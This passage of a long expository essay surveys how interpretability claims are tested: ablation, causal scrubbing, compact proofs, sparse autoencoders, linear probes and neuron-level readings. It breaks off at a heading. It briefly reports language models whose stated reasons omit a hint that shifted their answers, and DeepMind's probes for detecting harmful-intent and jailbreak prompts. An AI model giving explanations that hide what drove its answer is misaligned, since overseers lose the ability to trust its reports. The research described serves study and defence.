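It is hard to tell how often such tests mislead when nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying a chip that engineers understand completely. The chip, the MOS 6502, has 3,510 transistors and was the processor of the Apple I. They simulated it starting up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed it with the standard tools of neuroscience.

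They began by removing one transistor at a time, a form of ablation. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest were essential to just one game. Each transistor does a simple job, such as helping to add two numbers, which a game may or may not need. It would therefore be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor" because only that game stopped without it.

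Other tools did no better. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although those transistors had no direct role in setting it. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions found some real connections but missed others. Another method, which summarised the activity of all the transistors in six patterns, picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches memory between reading and writing, which are real features of the chip but don't explain how it computes.

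Jonas and Kording say that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Interpretability researchers can do something close to this by comparing two sentences that differ only in the order of the names, so a patch in GPT-2 is much better evidence than the removal of a transistor. But many ablation studies still show only that a behaviour needs a part, and as with the chip, that is little evidence of what the part does.

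### Scrubbing away everything else

A researcher using causal scrubbing must first say exactly what each part of the network computes. Suppose she claims that the S-inhibition heads pass on only whether the repeated name came first or second. Then replacing their outputs with those from any other sentence with the same order should not harm the model's performance, even if the names differ. Parts that she calls irrelevant can take their activations from any sentence. She makes all the replacements that her explanation allows, at every step back to the input, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

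Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. Claims about which heads matter and how some of them work preserved 84% to 88% of the model's performance, depending on which heads were explained. Explaining all of those heads at once preserved 72%. In a two-layer model, the standard account of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, preserved only 35%. After the researchers allowed the heads to use more information, such as three consecutive tokens instead of one, the figure rose to 86%.

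Causal scrubbing can still pass a bad explanation. It can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. An explanation can also score too well by leaving out parts of the model that hurt its performance, such as the two attention heads in GPT-2 that make it less likely to predict the correct name.

It is also hard to know what counts as a good score. A few months after publication, a member of the team commented, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." According to another comment on the post, Buck Shlegeris came to see the work mainly as a negative result about interpretability, and it helped persuade him and his colleagues to leave the field. He doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of any but toy models. In the same discussion, another researcher reported that the published explanation of how small networks do modular arithmetic had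 held up well under causal scrubbing, so the method does not reject every explanation.

### Comparing a circuit with random ones

Shi and colleagues turned the usual criteria into statistical tests. In the strictest version:

- The circuit should do better than the whole model on about half of the prompts, and worse on the other half.
- After the researcher removes the circuit, the remaining network's performance should be unrelated to the original model's.
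- Each connection in the circuit should matter more than a connection added at random.

Shi and colleagues tried these tests on six circuits. Two came from transformers built to run a known program, so the right circuit was known, and both passed every test. The other four came from trained models. The induction circuit passed two tests, a circuit for completing Python documentation passed one, and the Mary and John circuit passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the Mary and John circuit's connections with little effect. The circuit had passed Wang and colleagues' minimality test because that test was applied to whole heads and let the researchers choose what else to switch off.

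These standards are so strict that a circuit can fail them even if it describes the main mechanism correctly. A circuit that keeps 87% of the logit difference on average will probably do worse than the model on most prompts, and so fail the first test. That circuit still matched the model significantly better than random circuits did, even when those contained 90% of the model's connections. Passing the strict tests is also limited evidence, because a circuit passes the first two if the researchers fail to detect a difference or a relationship, which may just mean that they had too little data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens.

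A circuit might also change if the researchers had picked other prompts. They can check by drawing a new sample from their prompts, with repeats allowed, and searching for the circuit again. A connection that appears in 98 of a hundred such circuits is a safer finding than one that appears in 40. This test follows from Méloux and colleagues' proposal to treat explanations as statistical estimates. Shi and colleagues report that published circuits are not robust to changes in the experimental set-up. But Makou and colleagues found dozens of different circuits that seemed to carry out the same mechanism, so instability doesn't prove that an explanation is false.

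### Compact proofs

All these tests use a sample of inputs, so they can miss a rare failure. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues cover every input. Suppose a network receives two numbers from 0 to 99 and should output the larger. Checking every pair would take 10,000 runs. A researcher who knows that the network mostly copies the larger number can group the pairs by their larger number and do only 100 calculations, one for the worst case in each group.

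She also has to allow for everything she has not explained. Say that in 96% of pairs, the copying gives the right answer a lead of at least 3 logits, and each unexplained part could reduce the lead by up to 0.5. With four such parts, the lead is still at least 1, so she has proved an accuracy of at least 96%. With ten, the lead could vanish and she has proved nothing, even if the network never makes a mistake. A better explanation leaves less to allow for, so the bound is tighter. A false explanation may make the proof fail, but it can't lead her to prove something false about the network's accuracy.

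Gross and colleagues tried about a hundred proof strategies on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs tended to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. As in the example, the main obstacle was small unexplained errors that might all add up, and larger models have far more of these errors.

### Numbers fixed in advance

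In May 2026, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* put into practice its proposal that researchers set numerical thresholds before they begin. Its main subject was a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 weights that tracks nested brackets. An explanation had to clear four bars:

| What the researcher compares | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The probabilities given by the explanation and the model | average divergence below 0.0001 |
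| Their weights, after allowing for equivalent arrangements | squared error below 0.001 |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching each part | correlation above 0.99 |
| Predicted and measured losses after ablating each part | correlation above 0.99 |

The explanation met the last three thresholds, but it could hardly have failed them. It was a tidied and labelled version of the trained network, so the weights matched automatically, and the method of predicting effects was mathematically guaranteed to agree with the measurements. The paper acknowledges this. Only the first threshold was a real test for this network, and the result missed it by a factor of 1.74.

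The bars were more useful when the study applied the explanation to copies of the network trained from different random initial weights. The correlations for patching and ablation fell to between 0.52 and 0.69, a clear failure. Looking for the reason led to the paper's main finding, that the copies hold much the same information in their residual streams but in rotated coordinates. An SAE trained on one copy was worse than useless on another until a single rotation aligned the two. The same was true of nine copies of Pythia-70m.

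The study also found that attribution patching, a popular shortcut for estimating the effects of patches, can be unreliable. In three of five bracket networks, its estimates were negatively correlated with the real effects, and in Pythia-70m the correlation was only 0.05. A slower approximation reached 0.98. Researchers who use the shortcut to choose the parts of a circuit should check at least some of its estimates with real patches.

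### Controls without the key variable

A threshold doesn't help if something other than the supposed cause can produce a high score. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposed in September a control for this. The researcher repeats the whole procedure with the identity of the key variable removed, and counts only the difference:

specific effect = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control

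His test case was whether language models use the true cause of an answer when they explain it. He added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models this made that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more common. When asked for their reasons, though, most of the models he tested mentioned the expert in fewer than 2% of cases. That leaves open whether the hint still influences the explanation inside the network. Each kind of evidence for such an influence needs its own control:

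| Evidence that the hint is used | Control |
|---|---|
| A few parts of the network account for most of the effect | Parts of the same kind, in the same layers, that matter as much in general |
| Activations copied from the answering run change the explaining run | Activations from a run with a different hint, or with neutral text |
| Changing a direction that predicts the hint affects the explaining run | A direction fitted in the same way to shuffled hints |

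In the most promising case, a direction predicted the hint very accurately, and changing it had a much larger effect than changing a random direction of similar geometry. But changing a direction fitted to shuffled hints produced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the expert had named. None of the evidence from the three main models passed its control.

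A fourth model passed on one measure. Eftekharizadeh then found that the changes he had made differed in size between the real and control runs, which might explain the result. Changing the hint had also changed whether the hint agreed with the model's answer. He reported the pass with both problems instead of adjusting the test afterwards. He is similarly cautious about the failures, which he says show only that the influence is "not established", because the hint might act through a part of the network that he did not test.

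## Sparse autoencoders on larger models

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because single neurons and attention heads often have several functions. SAEs are also relevant to the doubt about scale, because researchers went from applying them to a one-layer transformer to applying them to GPT-4 within a year.

### How an SAE works

An SAE works on the activation x that a model produces for one token at one layer, often a list of several thousand numbers. Its encoder turns x into a longer list z, with one number for each of the SAE's units, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from z. This is the design that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used as their baseline:

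z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

rebuilt x = W_dec z + b

training loss = |x − rebuilt x|² + λ × (sum of the numbers in z)

The encoder subtracts a learned baseline b, which the decoder adds back. Each row of W_enc holds the pattern that one unit responds to, and c sets how strongly the pattern must be present before the unit becomes active. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of W_dec is one unit's direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active units, each multiplied by its unit's activity. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary.

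The first term of the loss penalises errors in rebuilding x. The second penalises unit activity, so that the SAE uses only a few units for each token. Without this second term, an SAE with more units than x has entries could copy x and reveal nothing. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Training could reduce the activity penalty just by making the numbers in z tiny and the directions very long, so Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) multiplied each unit's activity by the length of its direction in the penalty. The penalty also makes units' outputs too small. Suppose a unit with a direction of length 1 should output 10. If it outputs z, the loss is (10 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 10 − λ/2. With λ = 2, training therefore pushes the output towards 9. Gao and colleagues avoided this shrinkage by replacing the penalty with TopK, a rule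 that keeps the k largest numbers in z and sets the rest to zero.

Neither version of the loss measures whether a unit has an interpretable meaning. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large SAE with one active unit per token could give every possible activation its own unit. Such an SAE would reconstruct every activation perfectly without explaining any of them.

### From one layer to GPT-4

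The early success came on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on 8 billion of its MLP activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units, and looked most closely at one with 4,096 units. A team member rated SAE units and neurons without knowing which was which, using examples from each one's whole range of activity. He considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for the SAE units and 0 for the neurons, though he rated only 162 units and neurons.

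In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported three SAEs for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. About two weeks later, Gao and colleagues presented an SAE with 16 million units, trained on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens.

| Model | SAE units | Dead units | Reported quality |
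|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer (2023) | 4,096 | 4% | recovers 79% of the MLP's contribution to the loss |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | 34 million | 65% | rebuilds at least 65% of the variation in activations |
| GPT-4 (2024) | 16 million | 7% | gives the loss of a model trained with 10% of the compute |

Dead units were never active on a large sample of text. The largest SAE trained on Sonnet had only about 12 million live units. Gao and colleagues kept most of their units alive by aligning each unit's encoder pattern with its direction at the start of training, and by training dead units to predict what the live ones failed to reconstruct. The last column uses a different measure in each row, so it can't show whether quality rose or fell with model size.

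Many of Sonnet's units seemed meaningful. One was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on images of it, although the SAE had trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues raised this unit's activity to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical response, objects that most of the time this unit is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had reported that the unit also responded more weakly to other landmarks, and argued that its strongest activity matters most for behaviour.

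Another unit was active on errors in Python, C and Scheme code but not on misspellings in ordinary English. Forcing it on made the model report an error in correct code. Forcing it to a large negative value made the model predict the output that faulty code would have given without the bug. These interventions could have failed, so they are better evidence than a list of the examples that activate the unit most. However, the researchers chose such units for close study and did not test millions of them this way.

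The method could therefore find usable parts in a large model. It was less clear how much of the model those parts accounted for.

### Why 98% can be a poor score

One way to find out is to replace the model's activations with the rebuilt ones, let the model carry on, and measure its loss. Researchers often convert the result into a percentage:

share of loss recovered = (loss with the activation set to zero − loss with the SAE) ÷ (loss with the activation set to zero − normal loss)

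The comparison with zero is a weak test because setting the whole residual stream to zero at some layer erases everything the model has computed so far. The loss becomes so large that almost any replacement looks good.

Suppose a developer trains three models of the same design with different amounts of compute. The largest has a loss of 2.00, which rises to 12.00 when a researcher sets its residual stream to zero. The last column scores the smaller models as if they were SAE reconstructions of the largest:

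| What produces the predictions | Training compute | Loss | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, stream set to zero | – | 12.00 | 0% |
| Smallest model | 1% | 2.45 | 95.5% |
| Middle model | 10% | 2.20 | 98% |
| Largest model | 100% | 2.00 | 100% |

An SAE that raises the largest model's loss to 2.20 still recovers 98% of the loss. A model trained with a tenth of the compute could reach the same loss, so the missing 2% includes all the improvement from the last 90% of the compute.

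The published figures for GPT-4 are very close to this. The 16-million-unit SAE scored 98.2% against the zero baseline. When its output replaced the activations at a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the model, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Gao and colleagues recommend the compute figure as the more natural measure.

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online discussion among researchers, covers what this means for safety. One participant guesses that substituting an explanation that recovers less than 98% of GPT-4's performance, measured from a baseline that uses little more than word frequencies, would reduce the model to the level of GPT-3.5. An explanation could then score 90% by covering only what weaker and less worrying models also do. Another participant replies that the important differences between the two models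 may lie in a few places, which the explanation might happen to cover. Some of the lost performance may also come from the substitution itself, if it puts the model into states it never normally enters.

These replies are reasonable, but to confirm them a researcher would have to look at which predictions get worse, not just at the average loss. If they are mostly the hard ones that only the larger model gets right, the sceptic's worry is justified.

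The 79% for the one-layer model uses a less extreme baseline, removing one MLP instead of the whole residual stream. A dictionary of 131,072 units with a weaker activity penalty raised the figure to 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues still advise taking both numbers "with a significant grain of salt", because they expect each further gain to require more features than the last and because not every unit in the dictionary is interpretable.

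### Does the remainder shrink?

Larger dictionaries rebuild activations better, and the improvement is regular enough for researchers to fit equations to it. These are scaling laws, like those that developers use to predict how a language model's loss will fall as they spend more on training. For SAEs trained on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted:

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

Here error is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE does not reconstruct, and C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. The first term, 0.09, is constant, and the second shrinks slowly as compute grows because the exponent is small. Ten times the compute reduces the second term by about 18%, and halving it takes nearly 4,000 times the compute.

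They fitted a second law to SAEs that they trained until the error stopped falling. It depends on the number of units, n, and the number active at once, k. With k = 32, it comes to roughly:

error = 0.20 + 1.49 × n^(−0.163)

| SAE units | Error with 32 active | Error with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

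The last two rows extend the law well beyond the dictionaries used to fit it, so they are only a guide. On these figures, the remainder shrinks as the dictionary grows, but a sizeable part of it would be left at any dictionary size. Gao and colleagues had not been sure that there should be such a minimum. They suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, or structure that an SAE can't express. The scaling law can't distinguish noise, which would be harmless to leave out, from structure that might be part of how the model works.

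The most recent measurements follow the same pattern. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs on a middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, with 32 units active on an average token:

| SAE units | Variation rebuilt | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 65.3% | – |
| 32,000 | 68.1% | 2.8 points |
| 64,000 | 70.3% | 2.2 points |
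| 128,000 | 72.0% | 1.7 points |

Their fitted ceiling is 76%, which would leave about a quarter of the variation unexplained. The ceiling depends on how sparse the SAE has to be. Another design with only 32,000 units, but about 100 active at a time, already reached 76.3%. Researchers can always shrink the unexplained share by letting more units be active, but this makes the explanation of every token longer.

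An SAE of a given size leaves more unexplained in a larger model. Gao and colleagues found that in the GPT-4 family, larger models needed SAEs with more units to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as units were added. Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,000 units on Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. The SAEs rebuilt 79.6% of the variation in the model with 1.7 billion weights and 74.3% in the one with 8 billion.

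The compute needed to train a dictionary also grows faster than the dictionary's size. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens that an SAE with n features needed grew roughly as n^0.65, and the compute per token grows with n, so the total compute grows roughly as n^1.65. A dictionary ten times as large then takes about 45 times as much compute. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), estimates that a full map of a leading model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features. If the trend held, training a dictionary with a billion features would take more than 800 times as much compute as training one with 16 million.

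Templeton and colleagues estimated the shortfall another way, by checking whether particular concepts had their own units. Sonnet could list every London borough, but they found units for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had a unit depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training text. As a rule of thumb, finding a unit for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live units. The researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set of features, and that finding them all with the methods of the time would take much more compute than training Sonnet had.

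An SAE can represent a concept without having a single unit for it. For example, it could represent New York City by combining a unit for large cities that aren't capitals with another for places in New York State. A researcher who searches the dictionary for a New York City unit won't find one, and may wrongly conclude that the model has no such concept.

SAEs can also miss rare concepts, because they can't learn what their training data lack. If a feature appears in a fraction p of activations, and the samples are independent, the chance that U samples all lack it is (1 − p)^U. For a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens, a sample of 1 million tokens has a 90% chance of missing it, and a sample of 10 million has a 37% chance. Koriagin and colleagues found that, past a certain point, SAEs trained on reused activations reconstructed the variation almost as well as those trained on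 new ones, and reuse cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64. But a very rare feature adds almost nothing to the total variation, so this measure would barely change if the SAE missed it.

### Features that split and features that change

A larger SAE dictionary can add new features, but it can also split existing ones. The two larger dictionaries trained on Sonnet had earthquake units unlike anything nearby in the smallest one. The smallest dictionary also had a single San Francisco unit, while the next had two and the largest had eleven. If an SAE recovered a fixed set of features that the model uses, a larger dictionary would keep the old features and add new ones rather than split them.

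Bricken and colleagues found that, in the one-layer model, a unit for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, split into several as the SAE grew. The SAE had one base64 unit when it had 512 units in total, three when it had 4,096, and many more when it had 16,384. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The researchers could not explain the third until they decoded the strings it responded to and found ordinary text.

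They took an optimistic view of splitting, in which the model may have a very large set of true features in tight clusters, and a small dictionary summarizes each cluster. In that case, choosing the right dictionary size matters less because dictionaries of different sizes can all be accurate, like a map of a country and a map of one of its towns. However, a general unit can fail to activate on some of the cases it seems to cover because a more specific unit activates instead, which researchers call feature absorption. For example, a unit for words beginning with S might stay inactive on "short" because another unit represents that word. Someone reading the general unit's description would not expect the exception. More data does not always reduce absorption. Koriagin and colleagues found that it got worse in two of the three dictionary sizes they tested as they added more varied activations.

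The units also depend on chance, because training an SAE begins from random weights, set by a number called the seed. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations with different seeds. For an SAE with 131,000 units on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found that features varied with the seed in three language models and several SAE designs, although the older design with an activity penalty was more stable than TopK.

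Earlier results were more encouraging. Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs from two separately trained one-layer models and matched each unit in one with the most similar unit in the other. The median correlation between their activations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. However, those SAEs were far smaller and used the more stable design, and many units could lack a close match even with a median of 0.72.

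Two dictionaries with different units can both be useful. But if most units change with the random seed, a researcher can't treat one SAE's units as the definitive list of the model's concepts. She can retrain the SAE with different seeds and rely more on the units that recur, though these may just be the easiest to learn.

### Losing to simpler methods

None of this would matter much to an engineer if SAEs did useful jobs better than other tools. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of SAEs against other tools at recognising prompts in which a user intends harm. The team cared most about whether a detector would still work on kinds of prompt not included in its training data, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards.

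The competing method was a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. It was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE unit worked well, even on the training examples. A probe that used about 20 SAE units did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs on chat conversations closed about half of the gap between the two probes.

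A further test suggested a reason. The team trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's rebuilt activations, and these were also worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes on the originals. An activation is the sum of the rebuilt part and the remainder, so a probe with weights w computes:

w · x = w · (rebuilt x) + w · (remainder)

A detector that uses only the SAE's output loses the remainder, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the remainder were pure noise, losing it would not make detection worse. The result therefore suggests that the SAE leaves out some information about harmful intent. The team cut back its basic research on SAEs but kept them as one tool among several.

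SAEs also did badly at steering, which means changing a model's activations to push its answers towards a chosen concept. AxBench, a benchmark from early 2025, tested this on two Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion weights. A language model scored answers from 0 to 2 based on whether they contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt averaged about 0.89, and steering with SAEs averaged about 0.17. Even a very basic method, which steers with the difference between the average activations on text with and without the concept, scored 0.24. SAEs were not competitive at detecting concepts either.

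Part of the problem was how researchers picked the units. AxBench relied on existing descriptions of them, and a description based on what activates a unit can be a poor guide to how the unit affects the output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead used labelled examples to choose and label the units. SAEs then came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. This is a large improvement, but fine-tuning had performed worse than prompting on AxBench, and needing labelled examples removes one of the main attractions of SAEs.

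Steering with SAEs may have other advantages. *CorrSteer* (2025) reports that steering does less unintended damage to a model's other answers than fine-tuning does at similar accuracy. An engineer can also inspect the units she is changing and undo the change without retraining the model. These advantages may matter more than a benchmark score to someone correcting a fault in a model already in use.

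### Finding what nobody was looking for

A probe needs labelled examples of a concept, so it can only find concepts that someone has already thought of, whereas an SAE needs no labels. Kenny Peng and colleagues defended SAEs on this basis in 2025, arguing that researchers should use them to discover unknown concepts and other methods to act on known ones. On this view, DeepMind's test and AxBench tested SAEs on the wrong task, because both used concepts that people already knew.

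The hidden text inside base64 strings is a small example of such a discovery, since nobody would have trained a probe for it. Templeton and colleagues give another example, in which probing started from the wrong concept. Researchers studying a network trained on the board game Othello looked for a record of which squares held black pieces and which held white ones. The network instead recorded which pieces belonged to the player about to move and which to the opponent. This shows the risk of assuming which concepts a network uses, though the researchers found the right one without an SAE.

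SAEs may also help when labelled examples are very scarce. Templeton and colleagues took the few prompts they had used to find certain SAE units and built simple directions from them by subtracting activations on the negative examples from activations on the positive ones. They could not interpret any of these directions from the text that activated them most, and in most cases steering with them failed even where the SAE units had worked. The team tested only a few cases and warned against generalising from them. The result is compatible with DeepMind's, since DeepMind's probes had plenty of labelled data to learn from.

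The defence has limits. An SAE with a fixed number of units will leave out many concepts, mostly rare ones, and a researcher looking for unknown concepts can't tell which are missing. SAEs trained from different random seeds will leave out different ones. Discovery also takes a lot of compute, and DeepMind used more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute to build Gemma Scope, its public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 models. A concept found by reading a unit's top examples is still only a hypothesis, because such descriptions can fit random networks equally well. If the concept is one that nobody had considered, the researcher can collect examples of it and train a probe to check it.

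### The method in 2026

Researchers still train SAEs on large models. In May 2026, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) presented SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, including one with 30 billion weights. Their dictionaries have between 32,000 and 128,000 units, with 50 or 100 active at a time. The coverage is much wider than in 2024, when the Claude and GPT-4 studies each concentrated on one layer. But the dictionaries are more than a hundred times smaller than GPT-4's, even though the Qwen models have a wide range of abilities.

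A few groups have applied SAEs to larger models. In April 2025, the company Goodfire released SAEs for DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion weights, so the method runs on very large open models as well as on GPT-4. The careful measurements of 2026 still come from much smaller models. The scaling study by Koriagin and colleagues, from November, covers models with up to 8 billion weights, and its best dictionary in the main experiment leaves 28% of the variation unexplained.

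SAEs therefore still produce units that people can recognise and use when they are applied to larger models. But a complete dictionary looks less attainable at that scale, because larger models need more units, each doubling brings a smaller gain, and the error levels off above zero under the fitted scaling laws. A linear probe is the better first choice for a researcher who knows what she wants to detect and has labelled examples. An SAE is more useful if she doesn't yet know what to look for and has the resources to check the units it produces.

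## Reading single neurons in larger models

When Bricken and colleagues presented their SAEs in 2023, they wrote that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". Cammarata, who had helped persuade the field of this view, argued in October 2026 that it was mistaken. If he is right, researchers can interpret a network's neurons directly instead of training a second network that leaves part of the first unexplained.

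### The cat-and-car neuron

The evidence that Cammarata now disputes came from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), an image classifier from 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported that they could usually find a simple explanation for a neuron, but that networks often contain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. InceptionV1's neuron 4e:55, which responds strongly to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, became the best-known example.

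Superposition seemed to explain why some neurons respond to unrelated things. A network with more concepts than neurons could use one neuron to represent two of them, as long as they seldom occur together. Few photographs show a cat's face beside the front of a car, so the two would rarely interfere. *Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later neurons to recover. If networks combine concepts in this way, the mixture in any one neuron is close to arbitrary, and researchers have to separate the concepts, for instance with an SAE, before they can study them.

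Even a truly mixed neuron is weaker evidence of superposition than it looks. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways a neuron can come to respond to unrelated things. In one, the network stores its features at an angle to its neurons. For example, a network with two neurons might represent a cat as (1, 1) and a car as (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both, but the two directions are at right angles and the network has no more features than neurons, so there is no superposition.

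### A V shape instead

Cammarata now interprets neuron 4e:55 as a detector of V shapes. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on his essay, describes how his team reached this interpretation. Researchers had relied on feature visualisation, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts an image to raise a neuron's activation. Because InceptionV1 was trained on many pictures of cats and dogs, these images tended to contain whiskers and fur, whether or not those features were needed to activate the neuron. Cammarata's team constrained the algorithm to stay close to the activations that real images produce. They also looked for the images that lower the neuron's value most.

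Fox faces, the pointed fronts of cars, spurting flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat all raised the neuron's value. Round faces, balls and wheels lowered it. A researcher can set out what each reading predicts:

| Image | If the neuron packs cats and cars together | If the neuron detects V shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Flames that spread into a V | little or no response | response |
| A ball | little or no response | value pushed down |
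| A cat with a round face | response | little or no response |
| A van with a flat, square front | response | little or no response |

The flames and the round objects support the V-shape explanation. The cat and the van would be a harder test, because they could show that the neuron responds to cats and cars even without a V. The claim also needs to be more specific, since almost any photograph contains a V somewhere. A strong version would specify the V's angle, size and orientation, and predict the neuron's response to plain Vs on a blank background.

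Cammarata found the description by looking at images that the neuron had already responded to, which is also how just-so explanations arise. In an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, raters saw patterns in random directions about as often as in BERT's neurons. A useful baseline would therefore be how often people can describe the strongest images for a random direction in the same layer of InceptionV1 with a single shape.

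The other half of the old evidence led to a clearer prediction. If the network stored the car among dog neurons, some later neuron should read that combination and recover the car. Cammarata now reports that none does, and that he never saw another circuit of this kind. According to 高, his team traced the signal through the circuit and cut connections to see what changed. They concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, including dogs and cars seen head-on. The signal then goes to separate circuits for recognising cars and dogs.

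### Retraining the network

Superposition is hard to refute by examining a single neuron, because the hypothesis doesn't specify which concepts will share one and so is compatible with almost any mixture. But if a shortage of neurons causes the mixing, a network of the same size trained on the same data should still have mixed neurons, and a smaller one should have more mixing.

Cammarata tested both predictions by retraining InceptionV1. He kept its size and training data the same but made the kind of architectural changes that developers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer, but after retraining he found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used coarser categories rather than combining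 unrelated things. For example, they had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger version had neurons for particular cars.

These results count against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's last layer. They are less decisive than an accuracy score, because "easy to interpret" is a judgement, made here by the person with the hypothesis. The retrained network also differs from the one in *Zoom In*, and the original design still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains it. Researchers who trained SAEs on InceptionV1's early layers found extra curve detectors that don't correspond to any single neuron.

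For the mixtures that remain, Cammarata proposes a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first responds to one thing, then to related things, and then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In 高's example, a neuron starts with yellow rapeseed flowers, spreads to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and ends up responding to broccoli.

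With enough steps, someone could connect almost any two things like this, so the chain alone is weak evidence. The order of the steps is better evidence, because a researcher can check it against copies of the network saved during training. The neuron should respond to "diy" before it responds to "do it yourself". If neurons often acquired the more distant response first, or with nothing in between, recursive generalization would be wrong. Cammarata says he has watched neurons develop during training and that the idea has been right everywhere he has looked.

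### From 1.7% to 90%

In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started used GPT-4 to describe neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba language model with 32 billion weights, he and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. The researchers don't yet understand another 2% to 4%.

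A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in older language models mostly gave values of zero or more. In many recent models, including Qwen3-32B, a neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the residual stream, called the gate and the up value:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. If the gate is 4 and the up value is 2, the activation is about 7.9. If the up value is −2 instead, the activation is about −7.9. With a gate of −4, the activation is close to zero for both up values. The neuron can therefore be strongly positive on one kind of text and strongly negative on another, and Cammarata counts these as separate poles.

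This makes the comparison with 2023 less direct. A neuron with one job at each pole has two jobs, and would count as mixed if a single description had to cover it. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles pass in only 81% of neurons. The standards also differ, because the 2023 project scored how well descriptions predicted activations, whereas the 2026 audits judged how many jobs a pole has. The rise from 1.7% to 90% therefore reflects better tools, newer models and a new way of counting.

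Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it, and on what he counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which someone could count as one topic or several. The neuron also seemed to have unrelated functions until the researchers noticed that the next word was often "boat". Their tool had missed this because it analyzed only earlier text. He says early reviewers wanted a rough number, and warns readers not to treat it as precise.

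Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so the remaining 2% to 4% comes to between 65,000 and 130,000 poles that nobody yet understands.

### The companion paper

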